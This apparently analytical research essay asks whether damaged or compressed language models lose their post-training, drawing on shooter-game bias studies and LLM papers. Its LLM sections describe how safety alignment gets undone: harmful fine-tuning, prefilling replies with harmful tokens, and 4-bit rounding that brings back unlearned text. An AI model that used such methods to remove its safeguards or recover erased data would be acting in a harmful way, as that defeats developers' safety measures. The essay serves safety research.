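A closer parallel to a damaged language model would be someone who has an old association, learns a competing response, and then loses mental capacity. Psychologists have studied this situation with a video game about police shootings. Practice at the game removes a racial bias from players' decisions, and adding a second task can then show whether the improvement depends on spare attention. Testing practised and unpractised players, with and without the second task, also provides the four conditions needed to test for reversion.

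### What practice changes

In the first-person shooter task, photographs of Black and white men appear against realistic backgrounds. Players press one button to "shoot" a man who is holding a gun and another to hold fire if he has something harmless, such as a phone. Race does not predict who is armed, but unpractised players tend to shoot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men, and to fail to shoot armed white men more often than armed Black men. According to *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, this bias shows up more reliably in errors when players have 630 milliseconds to respond, and tends to appear in reaction times instead when they have 850.

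Researchers usually summarise the errors with two numbers from signal detection theory. Sensitivity measures how well a player tells armed men from unarmed ones. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence the player needs before shooting:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here *H* is the share of armed men the player shoots, *F* is the share of unarmed men the player shoots, and *z* converts each share into units of a standard normal distribution. A player with a lower criterion is readier to shoot. The racial gap is the criterion for white men minus the criterion for Black men, and it is zero for an unbiased player.

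In *Eliminating automatic racial bias*, Plant, Peruche and Butz (2005) showed that practice can remove the bias in errors. They gave 125 non-Black students 160 trials of a similar game. In the first half, the students made more mistakes when a Black face appeared with a harmless object than when it appeared with a gun (3.95 against 3.20, out of about 20 pictures of each kind). In the second half, the pattern was gone (2.58 against 2.93). In a second study, the bias was still absent a day later.

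Practice might have weakened the association between Black men and danger, or it might have taught people to keep the association from affecting their choices. Earlier experiments described in *When Practice Fails to Reduce Racial Bias in the Decision to Shoot* (Singh, Axt and colleagues, 2020) favour the second explanation. Police officers and practised students had no racial gap in their criterion for shooting, but they were still quicker to shoot an armed Black man than an armed white man, which suggests that the stereotype still came to mind. If people need attention to stop it from affecting their decisions, doing a second task at the same time should bring the bias back.

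### Practice put under load

To test this, Singh and colleagues recruited 139 non-Black students at the University of Chicago and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group practised the game for 116 trials, and the other had 16 trials to learn the controls. Everyone then played three blocks of 50 trials with a 630-millisecond limit, while a recorded voice read out a digit on each trial. Under low load, players ignored the voice. Under medium load, they said whether the digit was above or below five, and under high load they compared it with the previous digit. Block order varied between players. The researchers dropped 17 people, mostly for neglecting one of the two tasks, which left 122.

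| Group and load | Criterion, Black men | Criterion, white men | Racial gap | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, low | −0.03 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 15.5% |
| Trained, medium | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 20% |
| Trained, high | −0.06 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 21.5% |
| Novice, low | −0.25 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 16% |
| Novice, medium | −0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 23.5% |
| Novice, high | −0.12 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 24.5% |

Under low load, trained players had almost no racial gap and novices had a large one. Under high load, the two groups did not differ reliably. The effect of load on the racial gap therefore depended on whether people had practised (three-way interaction, F(1,115) = 6.58, p = .012). Singh and colleagues conclude that load eliminated the benefit of practice.

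However, the groups converged partly because novices became less biased. Between low and high load, the gap rose by 0.22 in trained players and fell by 0.17 in novices, so novices accounted for more than two fifths of the interaction. Nobody had predicted the fall in novices, and it was not significant by itself (p = .109). The rise in trained players was barely significant (p = .048). Singh and colleagues suggest that the hardest task may have left novices too busy to register race, much as Gilbert and Hixon's busy participants failed to bring a stereotype to mind.

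The novices under load correspond to a degraded base model. Their gap was smaller under high load (0.17) than under low load (0.34), which is evidence against load simply making everyone more biased and so strengthens the case for reversion. But the novices' results also make it harder to tell whether the trained players were reverting. Under high load, the trained players' gap was 0.23, closer to that of novices under high load than to that of novices under low load. The trained players may have been returning to how they would have played before practice, or load may have pushed both groups towards a similar, middling level of bias.

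Trained players also seem to have kept some of their training. They made slightly fewer errors than novices under high load, although their overall advantage in sensitivity was only marginal (p = .076). The largest change in trained players' errors between low and high load was in failing to shoot armed white men, which rose from 15% to 26%, so the returning bias did not consist mainly of shooting unarmed Black men. Their rate of failing to shoot armed Black men rose from 14% to 19%, and their rate of shooting unarmed men rose from 16% to 22% for Black men and from 17% to 19% for white men.

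The experiment was rather small for detecting this interaction. It had an 80% chance of detecting an η² (a measure of how much variation an effect explains) of 0.064, and the observed value was 0.054. Even if that is the true size, a study like this would detect it only about 70% of the time, and the true effect may be smaller. The novices were also gaining practice during the experiment, which would tend to shrink the difference between the groups. By the start of their last block they had completed 116 trials, as many as the trained group had completed before its first block. However, the interaction stayed significant when the researchers made their exclusion rule much stricter or looser.

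### More stereotyped errors without a stronger stereotype

People under load can make more stereotyped errors even if the stereotype has not become stronger. *Conceptualizing Control in Social Cognition* (Payne, 2005) explains how to check whether it has, using a method called process dissociation. The method is easiest to follow in the weapon identification task, where people see a Black or white face just before a picture of a gun or a tool and have to say which object they saw.

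The method assumes that two processes contribute to each answer. With probability *C*, the person stays in control and answers according to the object. When control fails, which happens with probability 1 − *C*, an automatic tendency decides. After a Black face, this tendency produces the answer "gun" with probability *A* and "tool" with probability 1 − *A*. The person can therefore make two kinds of error after a Black face, calling a tool a gun (the stereotyped error) or calling a gun a tool (the opposite error):

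$$P(\text{stereotyped error}) = A(1-C)$$

$$P(\text{opposite error}) = (1-A)(1-C)$$

Suppose *A* is 0.6, so the person leans slightly towards "gun" when control fails. The table shows what happens if control drops, and what happens if the tendency grows stronger instead.

| Invented case | *C* | *A* | Stereotyped errors | Opposite errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.6 | 12% | 8% |
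| Less control | 0.5 | 0.6 | 30% | 20% |
| Stronger tendency | 0.8 | 0.9 | 18% | 2% |

With less control, stereotyped errors rise from 12% to 30%, and their lead over the opposite errors grows from 4 points to 10. But the underlying tendency hasn't changed, since the opposite errors rise in the same proportion, from 8% to 20%. If the tendency had grown stronger while control stayed the same, the opposite errors would have become rarer.

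The same reasoning applies to a language model. If compression makes a model give more stereotyped answers, its bias may be unchanged, and it may just be failing more often to use the information in the prompt. To tell whether the bias has become stronger, a researcher also has to count the errors that go against the stereotype.

Experiments on people have found both decreases in *C* and increases in *A*. Payne reports that time pressure increased stereotyped errors by lowering *C*, with no effect on *A*. *Stereotypes as Dominant Responses* (Lambert, Payne and colleagues, 2003) found the same when people expected others to learn of their answers. This expectation made people more prejudiced, especially if they were socially anxious. *Best laid plans* (Payne, Lambert and Jacoby, 2002) found that drawing people's attention to race raised *A* and left *C* unchanged.

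Loss of control alone doesn't explain the shooting results. Singh and colleagues also analysed their data with process dissociation and found the same pattern as with the criterion. In this game, *A* is the probability of shooting when control fails. Rough estimates from their average error rates put *A* for trained players under low load at 0.53 for both Black and white men. Under high load it was 0.54 for Black men and 0.42 for white men, a racial difference that a drop in *C* could not have created. Among novices, the difference shrank under high load, from about 0.16 to 0.10.

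Practice had probably taught players to keep race out of their guesses, and doing so took attention. This is more plausible than a few minutes of listening to digits strengthening anyone's association between race and danger. If it is right, *A* depends partly on effort and so is not purely automatic. Payne acknowledges that some of the method's assumptions are controversial.

Singh and colleagues think players probably got better at finding and identifying the object in the man's hand. That fits the trained group's slightly better accuracy under load. But under low load, where practice made the biggest difference to bias, the two groups made almost the same number of errors, so better recognition of guns and phones can't be the whole explanation.

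### Other studies of load and fatigue

Most earlier studies tested people who had not practised. Singh and colleagues report that load and fatigue generally made these people less accurate but not more racially biased. The same group cites Govorun and Payne (2006) as showing that accuracy fell after a tiring task, while *When Fatigue Turns Deadly* (Ma, Correll and colleagues, 2013) cites the same experiment as showing that racial bias rose. Both descriptions could be right, depending on how bias is counted, because a loss of control produces more stereotyped errors as well as more errors overall.

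Singh and colleagues name the study by Ma and colleagues as the one exception. In its first experiment, 77 students did either 300 or 30 trials of a tiring task, naming the colour of a word while ignoring its meaning. In the shooting game afterwards, racial bias in reaction times was 34 milliseconds in the 300-trial group and 19 in the other (p = .05). Neither group showed racial bias in errors, probably because the 850-millisecond limit made errors rare. The method relies on ego depletion, which had almost no effect in the large replication by Vohs and colleagues.

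The second experiment tested 224 police recruits on their first day of training. Recruits who had slept less the night before had a larger racial gap in their criterion. The estimated gap was 0.12 for those who slept about an hour and a half less than average and 0.04 for those who slept about an hour and a half more (again p = .05). How long recruits slept on a typical night made no difference. Ma and colleagues point out that anxious recruits may have slept badly and also been more biased for other reasons.

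Muraven, in *Prejudice as Self-Control Failure*, reports a result closer to the pattern in trained players. In two studies, using up people's self-control increased prejudice only among those who normally tried to control it. This fits the idea that load or fatigue removes a learned restraint, but the result also depends on ego depletion, and people were not randomly assigned to try to control their prejudice.

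Experienced police officers are a stricter test, because they have far more training than a student who practises for 116 trials. James, James and Vila (2017), in *Does the "reverse racism effect" withstand the test of police officer fatigue?*, put patrol officers through simulated encounters right after the last of five shifts of nearly 11 hours each, and again after three days' rest. Fatigue had no significant effect on their shooting, whatever the suspect's race. The officers were more reluctant to shoot Black suspects in both sessions. Long shifts may impair people less than a task that competes for attention at the moment of decision, so this result doesn't directly contradict Singh and colleagues, but it suggests that well-established training can withstand fatigue.

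Nobody appears to have repeated Singh and colleagues' experiment. Later studies have either tested load without measuring racial bias or tested training without load. In *Effects of reinforcement sensitivity, impulsivity, and working memory on shoot/don't shoot performance* (Horn, Paletta and colleagues, 2026), officers and civilians processed a complicated dispatch message before video encounters. The extra load led to more wrongful shootings, and officers made as many as civilians did, but the study's measures did not include race. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Data from Behavior Analysis on Anti-Black Bias* describes an experiment by Passarelli and colleagues with 116 white adults in Ireland. Two kinds of training left participants with no racial bias in a shooting game, but the researchers did not follow up with them later.

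Results from one of these tasks may not carry over to another. Laukenmann and Calanchini (2025) gave 372 people closely matched versions of the weapon and shooting tasks and a third test of racial associations. Estimates of each person's control and automatic responding were highly correlated across the tests, but estimates of their racial bias were only moderately correlated.

Singh and colleagues suggest that training might last better if people practised under the conditions they will later face. They cite an experiment in which golfers who had trained under pressure were less likely to choke when the stakes were high. In *Psychologists explore cops' decisions to shoot* (2021), a University of Colorado news release, Singh listed studying this kind of training and repeating the team's own experiment with police officers as future research.

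## Why might a damaged model lose its post-training first?

In the shooting experiment, a second task seemed to undo the players' most recent learning. Damage could do the same to a language model only if post-training is easier to lose than pretraining. There are two main arguments that it is. One is that a model sees far more text in pretraining, so the effects of pretraining should be harder to lose. The other is that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a reply, so damage would only have to undo a small change.

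### Models as springs

Ji, Wang and colleagues made the argument about quantity of text in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), which won a best paper award at ACL 2025, a leading computational linguistics conference. They call a model elastic if a simple operation, using far less data than its post-training, can bring it back close to its original behaviour.

Their theory treats a language model as a compressor. A model that predicts text well can also store it in little space, because a code can give short labels to likely tokens and long labels to unlikely ones. A token with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and a token with probability 1/8 costs three. The length of a compressed text is

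$$L(x) = \sum_{k} -\log_2 p(x_k \mid x_{<k})$$

where $p(x_k \mid x_{<k})$ is the probability the model gives to token $x_k$ after seeing the tokens before it. Pretraining minimises this same quantity. The compression rate, γ, is the compressed length divided by the original length, so a lower rate means that the model has learned a dataset better.

Ji and colleagues then simplify the problem by writing all text as 0s and 1s and representing each dataset as a tree. Each path from the root is a possible text, and each branch's weight reflects how often the data follow it. A model can store the tree correctly down to a certain depth, which is greater for larger models. When a model learns several datasets, its tree is the average of their trees, weighted by dataset size, so a huge dataset largely determines the tree's shape.

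Some datasets are easier to compress than others, so the theory compares them using a normalized compression rate, log *M* − γ, where *M* is the number of end points in the dataset's tree.

The main theorem concerns a large dataset, such as the pretraining text, and a small one, such as the post-training data. A third dataset, smaller still, disturbs what the model has learned. Let *k* be the size of the large dataset divided by the size of the small one, and *l* the size of the disturbance divided by the size of the small one. If γ₁ and γ₂ are the normalized rates for the large and small datasets, the theorem says that

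$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

where Θ means "of the same order as". If a model saw 10,000 times as much text in pretraining as in post-training, a small disturbance should change its fit to the post-training data roughly 10,000 times as much.

Ji and colleagues compare pretraining and post-training to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the pair, both springs feel the same force, but the stiffer one stretches less. A spring's stiffness represents the size of a dataset, and its stretch represents the change in the KL divergence between the model's output and that dataset. Pretraining has the stiffer spring because its dataset is larger, so post-training should be lost first.

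### What the theorem leaves out

The ratio in the theorem is plausible, but there is a problem with the direction of the change. Ji and colleagues conclude that the model gets worse at compressing both datasets. Before the disturbance, however, the idealised model's tree is exactly the average of the two datasets, which makes it the best possible compressor for the two together. A very small change to something already at its best leaves the total almost unchanged, so

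$$k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl} + \frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} \approx 0$$

If the model gets worse at one dataset, it must get better at the other, and its fit to the small dataset changes *k* times as much as its fit to the large one.

Whether the model's fit to the pretraining data or the post-training data gets worse depends on the new data. Text that contradicts the post-training data and resembles the pretraining text will weaken post-training, as elasticity predicts, but unrelated text won't necessarily do so. In the case the proof covers, where the three datasets are independent, the fit to the small post-training dataset improves slightly, because mixing in more text smooths the model's predictions. The paper overlooks this partly because it treats a rise in log *M* − γ as worse compression, although by its own definition a rise means better compression. The theorem is therefore better evidence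 of how much the fit to a small dataset changes than of whether it gets worse.

The theory also assumes that every dataset follows the same heavy-tailed pattern, a Pareto distribution, in which a few continuations are much more probable than the rest. Ji and colleagues call this the main theoretical limitation of their work. The idealised model also learns all its data at once, but real models go through post-training last, and recent training can influence a model more than its share of the data would suggest.

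The biggest gap in applying the theorem to damage is that it only covers disturbing a model by training it on more data. Deleting weights, rounding them or adding noise doesn't add training data. To connect the two, someone would need to show that a given kind of damage affects a model's predictions in the same way as a small extra dataset, and that this imaginary dataset resembles pretraining text more than post-training data. Without that, elasticity suggests the hypothesis about damage but doesn't imply it.

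### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions on real models. The first, resistance, is that moving a model back towards its base is easier than moving it further away. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B on three datasets, saving a copy of each model after each third of training. They then trained earlier copies on answers written by later copies, and vice versa.

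Training backwards gave a lower loss (a measure of prediction error) in all 27 comparisons. For Llama-2-7B on a general instruction dataset, the loss was 0.159 going back from the second copy to the first and 0.202 going forward. Other gaps were tiny, and the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721. However, the two directions used different answers as training data. If the earlier copies wrote more predictable answers, the backward loss would be lower even without any pull towards the base model.

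The second prediction, rebound, is that a model with more post-training falls back faster when someone trains it in the opposite direction. Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They did the same with safe and unsafe answers to questions. Models that had seen more positive examples started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The scores dropped steeply at first, then levelled off.

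Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the initial drop was steeper in the larger models. It was also steeper in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text. The pattern held with a different training method and with the order reversed, so that negative reviews came first.

These tests don't establish a return to pretraining. A model that has learned to write only positive reviews will write fewer of them after training on negative ones, whether or not anything pulls it towards its base model. The base model presumably writes both kinds, so the share of positive reviews will pass near the base model's level as it falls. We therefore can't use that share to tell whether a model is reverting or just learning the new data. The share may also have fallen faster in larger models because they learn more from a few examples.

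The spring analogy doesn't clearly predict the main result either. A larger post-training dataset should act like a stiffer spring and stretch less, but the models with more positive training fell faster.

### Rebound without a special role for pretraining

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) offer a different explanation in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. Fine-tuning on example answers raises the probability of the tokens in those examples and lowers the probability of other tokens, especially those the model currently favours most. A model that strongly favours one kind of answer is therefore pushed strongly away from it when the training data change.

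They split the change in a model's behaviour into a driving force, which depends on the new data, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's current state. In the simplest case, at a single position in the text, the rebound force is

$$F = -\pi^{+}\sum_i (\tilde{\pi}^{+}_i)^2 + \pi^{-}\sum_i (\tilde{\pi}^{-}_i)^2$$

Here π⁺ is the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer, and π⁻ is the probability that it doesn't. The terms with a tilde are the probabilities of each next token *i* within those two kinds of answer. A sum of squares is close to 1 when one token has nearly all the probability and small when many tokens share it. A model with narrow, repetitive answers thus gets a strong push away from its current behaviour, whether that behaviour is good or bad. The formula does not include the size of the pretraining dataset.

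Experiments on base versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen fit this account. Models that had learned to be safe became unsafe quickly when trained on unsafe answers, but models that had learned harmful behaviour recovered after a few steps of training on harmless data. Models whose safety training used a fixed refusal template lost it faster than those trained on varied refusals. This happened even when the later training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety, so a trained behaviour can fade without opposing data.

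Huang and colleagues also tested whether a model returns to its earlier state when its score does. They trained models on a behaviour, reversed it until the score roughly matched that of the starting model, and then taught the behaviour again. Models relearned it faster the longer the original training had lasted, so some trace of that training had evidently survived the reversal. A damaged model that scores like its base may likewise have kept more of its post-training than its behaviour suggests.

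### What harmless further training does

A better test of elasticity uses training data that don't oppose the original training and measures the distance to both the base and the post-trained model. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* with Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. They compared fine-tuning on 3,000 random examples, the 3,000 that would change the model's weights the most, and 3,000 that would change them moderately.

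| Model and examples used | KL divergence involving the base model | KL divergence involving the post-trained model | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, largest changes | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, moderate changes | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, largest changes | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
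| Llama-3.1-8B, moderate changes | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

Training on the examples that required the largest changes left both models closest to their base models and least safe. Before any of this training, harmful requests succeeded only 2.1% of the time with Qwen and 3.2% with Llama. These results are more direct evidence of reversion than the rebound tests.

However, the kind of examples used may explain much of this shift towards the base model. The examples that required the largest changes tended to be tasks with very short answers, such as classification, while the post-trained models normally wrote long ones. Learning to answer briefly could make a model's output more like its base model's without any general tendency to revert to pretraining. Bach and colleagues also checked whether these examples moved the model's weights back towards the base model, and found modest correlations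 in the last layer (0.18 to 0.41) and essentially none in the middle layers.

The clearest evidence against elasticity comes from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied what the pretraining text said about AI. One model saw ordinary web text, and another saw the same text with about 1% invented documents added, in which AI systems behave well. The models then answered questions that offered an AI a good and a bad course of action. Before post-training, on questions related to the invented documents, the model trained only on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the other model.

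All the models then went through the same post-training. To see whether they would drift back, Tice and colleagues trained them further on about 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, far more training than in the rebound tests, which used at most 2,000 examples. The models' rates of choosing the bad action generally stayed at their post-training levels rather than returning to those at the end of pretraining.

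Post-training had made the model with the invented documents behave slightly worse, so reverting to its pretraining should have improved its behaviour. Its behaviour didn't improve, but its base and post-trained rates were so close that a partial reversion would have been hard to detect.

The extra training may also have been too similar to post-training to test the theory. It used a chat format, and some of its data came from the same collection as the models' post-training data, so it could have reinforced what the models had learned in post-training. The study therefore contradicts the idea that any further training pulls a model back to its base, but it doesn't show what training on less similar data would do.

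In another test, Tice and colleagues found that pretraining on text about well-behaved AI did not protect models against harmful fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. Every model began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and the one with this pretraining was not consistently better than the others. If pretraining set a default that was hard to change, that model should have resisted the fine-tuning for longer.

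### Safety in the first few words

The other argument for fragility is about where post-training changes a reply, rather than how much data it uses. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat started 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The KL divergence between post-trained and base models on harmful answers was also much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

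Base models rarely give harmful answers when their replies start with a refusal. The Llama-2-7B base model normally gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but this dropped to 2.1% when the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue. For the Gemma-7B base model, the rate dropped from 85.4% to 1.0%. Refusals in pretraining text presumably continue as refusals, so safety training can succeed just by making this kind of opening more likely.

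Conversely, when the researchers started a post-trained model's reply with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the chance that the model would continue it rose from near zero to over 50% as they added more tokens. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples also changed the model's predictions most for the first few tokens. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights and to 87.9% after six.

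Qi and colleagues think safety training is shallow because it rarely covers replies that start out harmful. People who write example answers don't normally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that consistently opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful beginning, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

Damage could therefore cause base-like behaviour without pulling the weights towards the base model. If damage disrupts the opening of a refusal, the model may continue much as its base would, because safety training changed little in the rest of the reply. Researchers could test this by giving the damaged model a refusal opening, as Qi and colleagues did with base models. If the model then continues safely, the damage probably disrupted only the opening.

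But a change concentrated in a few tokens isn't necessarily easy to destroy. A model that opens with one of two phrases 96% of the time must give them a much higher probability than other openings, so small errors might not be enough to make another opening the most likely. The argument explains why losing the change to the first few tokens has large effects, but not why damage would affect those tokens first. It also applies mainly to refusals. Reasoning training, for example, has to affect long stretches of text, so there is less reason to expect its effects to be concentrated in the first few tokens.

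### Tokens that the base model still favours

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues looked for traces of the base model later in a reply (*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*). They call a token base-favoured if the base model gives it a higher probability than the post-trained model does. Their explanation is that the training signal is strongest for the first tokens and weakens over the reply, so post-training never finishes changing the later tokens.

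At the start of a reply, there were about 45 base-favoured tokens for harmful requests, compared with 30 for ordinary ones. Fifteen tokens into the reply, the counts were about 35 and 25. Most were not harmful words. The most frequent was the marker that ends a text, followed by brackets, line breaks and other punctuation. If damage does bring back the base model, the earliest signs might be odd formatting or replies that stop in the wrong place.

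The counts are weak evidence that training was incomplete, though. Any two models that give different probabilities will have some base-favoured tokens, because probabilities add up to 1, so one token's probability can rise only if others fall. The counts were also highest at the start of a reply, where post-training had changed the model most. The counts therefore seem to measure how much the two models differ rather than how much of the base model remains. Some of the difference may not come from post-training, since the comparison used the Llama-3.1 base model and the post-trained Llama-3.

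A follow-up experiment shows more clearly that these tokens matter. Bach and colleagues lowered the scores of base-favoured tokens as the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B wrote, which pushed its output further from the base model's. When its reply was started with four tokens of a harmful answer, the model produced harmful output 0.2% of the time, down from 47.5%. Its results on most tests of general ability changed by no more than a point or two. Moving the output towards the base model's would therefore plausibly make it less safe, but the experiment doesn't show that damage moves it in that direction.

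### How much of the weight update a model needs

If post-training is fragile, a model should suffer when someone removes or blurs part of its weight update. Two older studies found that it can lose surprisingly much. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, randomly set a share *p* of the entries in the update to zero and multiplied the rest by 1/(1 − *p*). If they removed 90%, for instance, they made each remaining entry ten times as large. The errors tend to cancel across the many entries that feed into each calculation, so the update's average effect stays the same:

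$$(1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{1-p}\cdot\Delta h = \Delta h$$

where Δ*h* is the change that the full update makes to a layer's output. The models they tested could lose 90% of the update, and in some cases 99%, with little effect on performance. Larger models tolerated more.

Without the multiplication, removing only 30–40% of the update made performance noticeably worse. Removal alone weakens the whole update, which moves the model part of the way back to its base. The multiplication keeps the update's average strength intact, so the removal only adds random errors. The trained behaviour could therefore survive losing most of the update's detail, but not a large loss of its overall strength.

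In *BitDelta*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) kept every weight change from post-training but stored it coarsely. They used one bit to record whether each weight had gone up or down, and set the size of every change in a weight matrix to the average for that matrix. They then calibrated these sizes so that the compressed model's outputs matched the original's. After calibration, most scores were close to those of the original post-trained model, but the results before calibration are more informative about reversion.

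| Model and test | Base model | Post-trained model | One-bit update, uncalibrated | One-bit update, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B Chat, truthfulness | 39.0 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 45.0 |
| Llama-2-7B Chat, maths | 13.6 | 22.7 | 18.3 | 20.2 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct, maths | 37.8 | 32.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 |
| Llama-2-70B Chat, maths | 52.7 | 47.6 | 42.4 | 48.8 |

In the smaller Llama model, both scores moved towards the base model's. The Mistral result is stronger evidence, because post-training had lowered that model's maths score and coarse storage raised it back to about the base model's level. Post-training had also lowered the largest Llama model's maths score, but coarse storage lowered it further, as ordinary damage would.

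Arithmetic may explain part of the movement towards the base model. If the entries in an update follow a bell curve, replacing each entry's size with the average keeps only about 64% (2/π) of the update's strength in its original direction. The rest of the stored update is error. Before calibration, such a model has moved about a third of the way back to its base and picked up some noise, so we should expect a mixture of reversion and damage.

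Some random-looking errors are harmful. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) argues that errors in the update cancel only if they are unrelated to the gradient, which measures how much a change in each weight would affect the model's loss. Small errors that consistently line up with the gradient can add up to a large effect.

The update may also be less redundant in newer models, because post-training has become much more extensive since 2023. Yu and colleagues found that their method stopped working after further pretraining, when the weights had changed by around 0.03 rather than by 0.002 or less.

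These experiments all damage only the update and leave the base model's weights intact, whereas ordinary compression damages both. When Yu and colleagues randomly removed just 10% of a post-trained model's full weights, its performance collapsed, in some cases almost to zero, so the model broke down rather than reverting to its pretrained behavior. Practical pruning methods, however, choose which weights to remove more carefully. Rounding might affect the update more than the base weights, since it can erase very small changes, as it did with unlearning.

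## Does rounding a model's weights erase its post-training?

Whether rounding erases a weight update depends partly on how large the update is compared with the gaps between storable values. In the simplest kind of quantization, a group of weights shares one step size, and each weight moves to the nearest multiple of that step. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the step for *N*-bit storage as

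$$s = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where max|*w*| is the size of the largest weight in the group. If that is 0.8, the step is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. Suppose post-training raises a weight from 0.230 to 0.236. At 4 bits both values round to 0.2, so the stored weight is the same as if the post-training had never happened. At 8 bits they round to 0.23125 and 0.2375, and the change survives.

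An update smaller than the step can still change the rounded weight, though. If post-training raises a weight from 0.248 to 0.254, the weight crosses the midpoint between 0.2 and 0.3, so its 4-bit value rises by 0.1, about seventeen times the original change.

### Forgotten text comes back

The best evidence that rounding can undo training comes from unlearning. Zhang and colleagues took models fine-tuned on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels and trained them to forget some of that text. One method, gradient ascent, makes the text less likely, and another, negative preference optimization, treats it as an example of a bad answer. Most versions also included training to protect the model's other knowledge. The models with this added training kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget before rounding, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits changed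 little.

The table shows some of the results for news articles. Scores measure overlap with the correct text, with 100 as a perfect match.

| Model | Recall of forgotten text: full precision / 4-bit | Knowledge to be kept: full precision / 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 / 34.2 | 55.2 / 48.2 |
| Never fine-tuned on the forgotten articles | 20.8 / 18.5 | 55.0 / 46.5 |
| Unlearned by gradient ascent | 14.1 / 33.8 | 23.1 / 45.8 |
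| Unlearned by negative preference optimization | 0.3 / 33.2 | 38.6 / 48.2 |

This comes close to the four-cell design, with the model before unlearning in place of the base model. After rounding, the unlearned models recalled almost as much as the rounded model that hadn't been through unlearning. Rounding doesn't make models recite articles they were never trained on, because recall fell slightly in the model that wasn't fine-tuned on the articles. Unlearning had also damaged knowledge that the models were meant to keep, and rounding repaired most of this damage. This is good evidence of reversion, because ordinary degradation would have made the damage worse, as it did in the first two rows.

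However, the models reverted to their state before unlearning, not to a base model. They had learned the articles through fine-tuning after pretraining, and much of that fine-tuning survived the rounding that removed the unlearning. After rounding, the original fine-tuned model scored 34.2 on the forgotten articles, while the model that had never trained on them scored 18.5. For the Harry Potter novels, the scores were 85.3 and 13.6.

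*DurableUn* (2026) found a similar pattern on another unlearning benchmark, where 4-bit rounding brought forgotten material back and 8-bit rounding did not. But *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) found that rounding brought little back after ordinary unlearning of the same news articles and novels that Zhang and colleagues used. Two of its models, which were unlearned by gradient ascent while protecting other knowledge, recalled none of the novels' text before or after 4-bit rounding, although the original model still scored 94.8 after rounding. Recovery must therefore depend on how the unlearning changes the weights.

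### Why matching values don't prove erasure

Zhang and colleagues argue that unlearning changes the weights so little that rounding gives the original and unlearned models nearly the same weights. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured this in a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model that had unlearned news articles. Its weights had changed by an average of 2.97 × 10⁻⁵, while the 4-bit rounding step was 0.268, about 9,000 times larger. After rounding, between 99.94% and 100% of the weights were the same in both models, depending on whether each weight matrix had its own step or the whole model shared one.

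The overlap was also at least 99% at 8 bits, so it may not be proof of erasure. Zhang and colleagues found that a model unlearned by the same method still recalled none of the forgotten text verbatim after 8-bit rounding, but scored 25.0 after 4-bit rounding. The two teams may not have set the 8-bit step the same way, but the comparison suggests that two models can share nearly all their rounded values and still behave differently.

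A simple calculation shows how this is possible. It relies on assumptions that real models may not meet. Suppose that each weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding boundaries, and that post-training changes *n* weights independently by the same small amount δ. An update then carries a weight across a boundary with probability δ/*s*. When it does, the stored value moves by a whole step, so the average change is

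$$\frac{\delta}{s}\cdot s = \delta$$

Rounding therefore preserves the update on average. Using the figures from Mishra and Mehreen, about 111 weights in a million would cross a rounding boundary, and each would move by 0.268. Their combined movement would be about 29.7, the same as the total from changing all million weights by 2.97 × 10⁻⁵ each.

The result is noisy because chance determines which weights cross. Each stored change has a variance of about *s*δ, so the ratio of the total signal to its random variation is

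$$\frac{n\delta}{\sqrt{n s\delta}} = \sqrt{\frac{n\delta}{s}}$$

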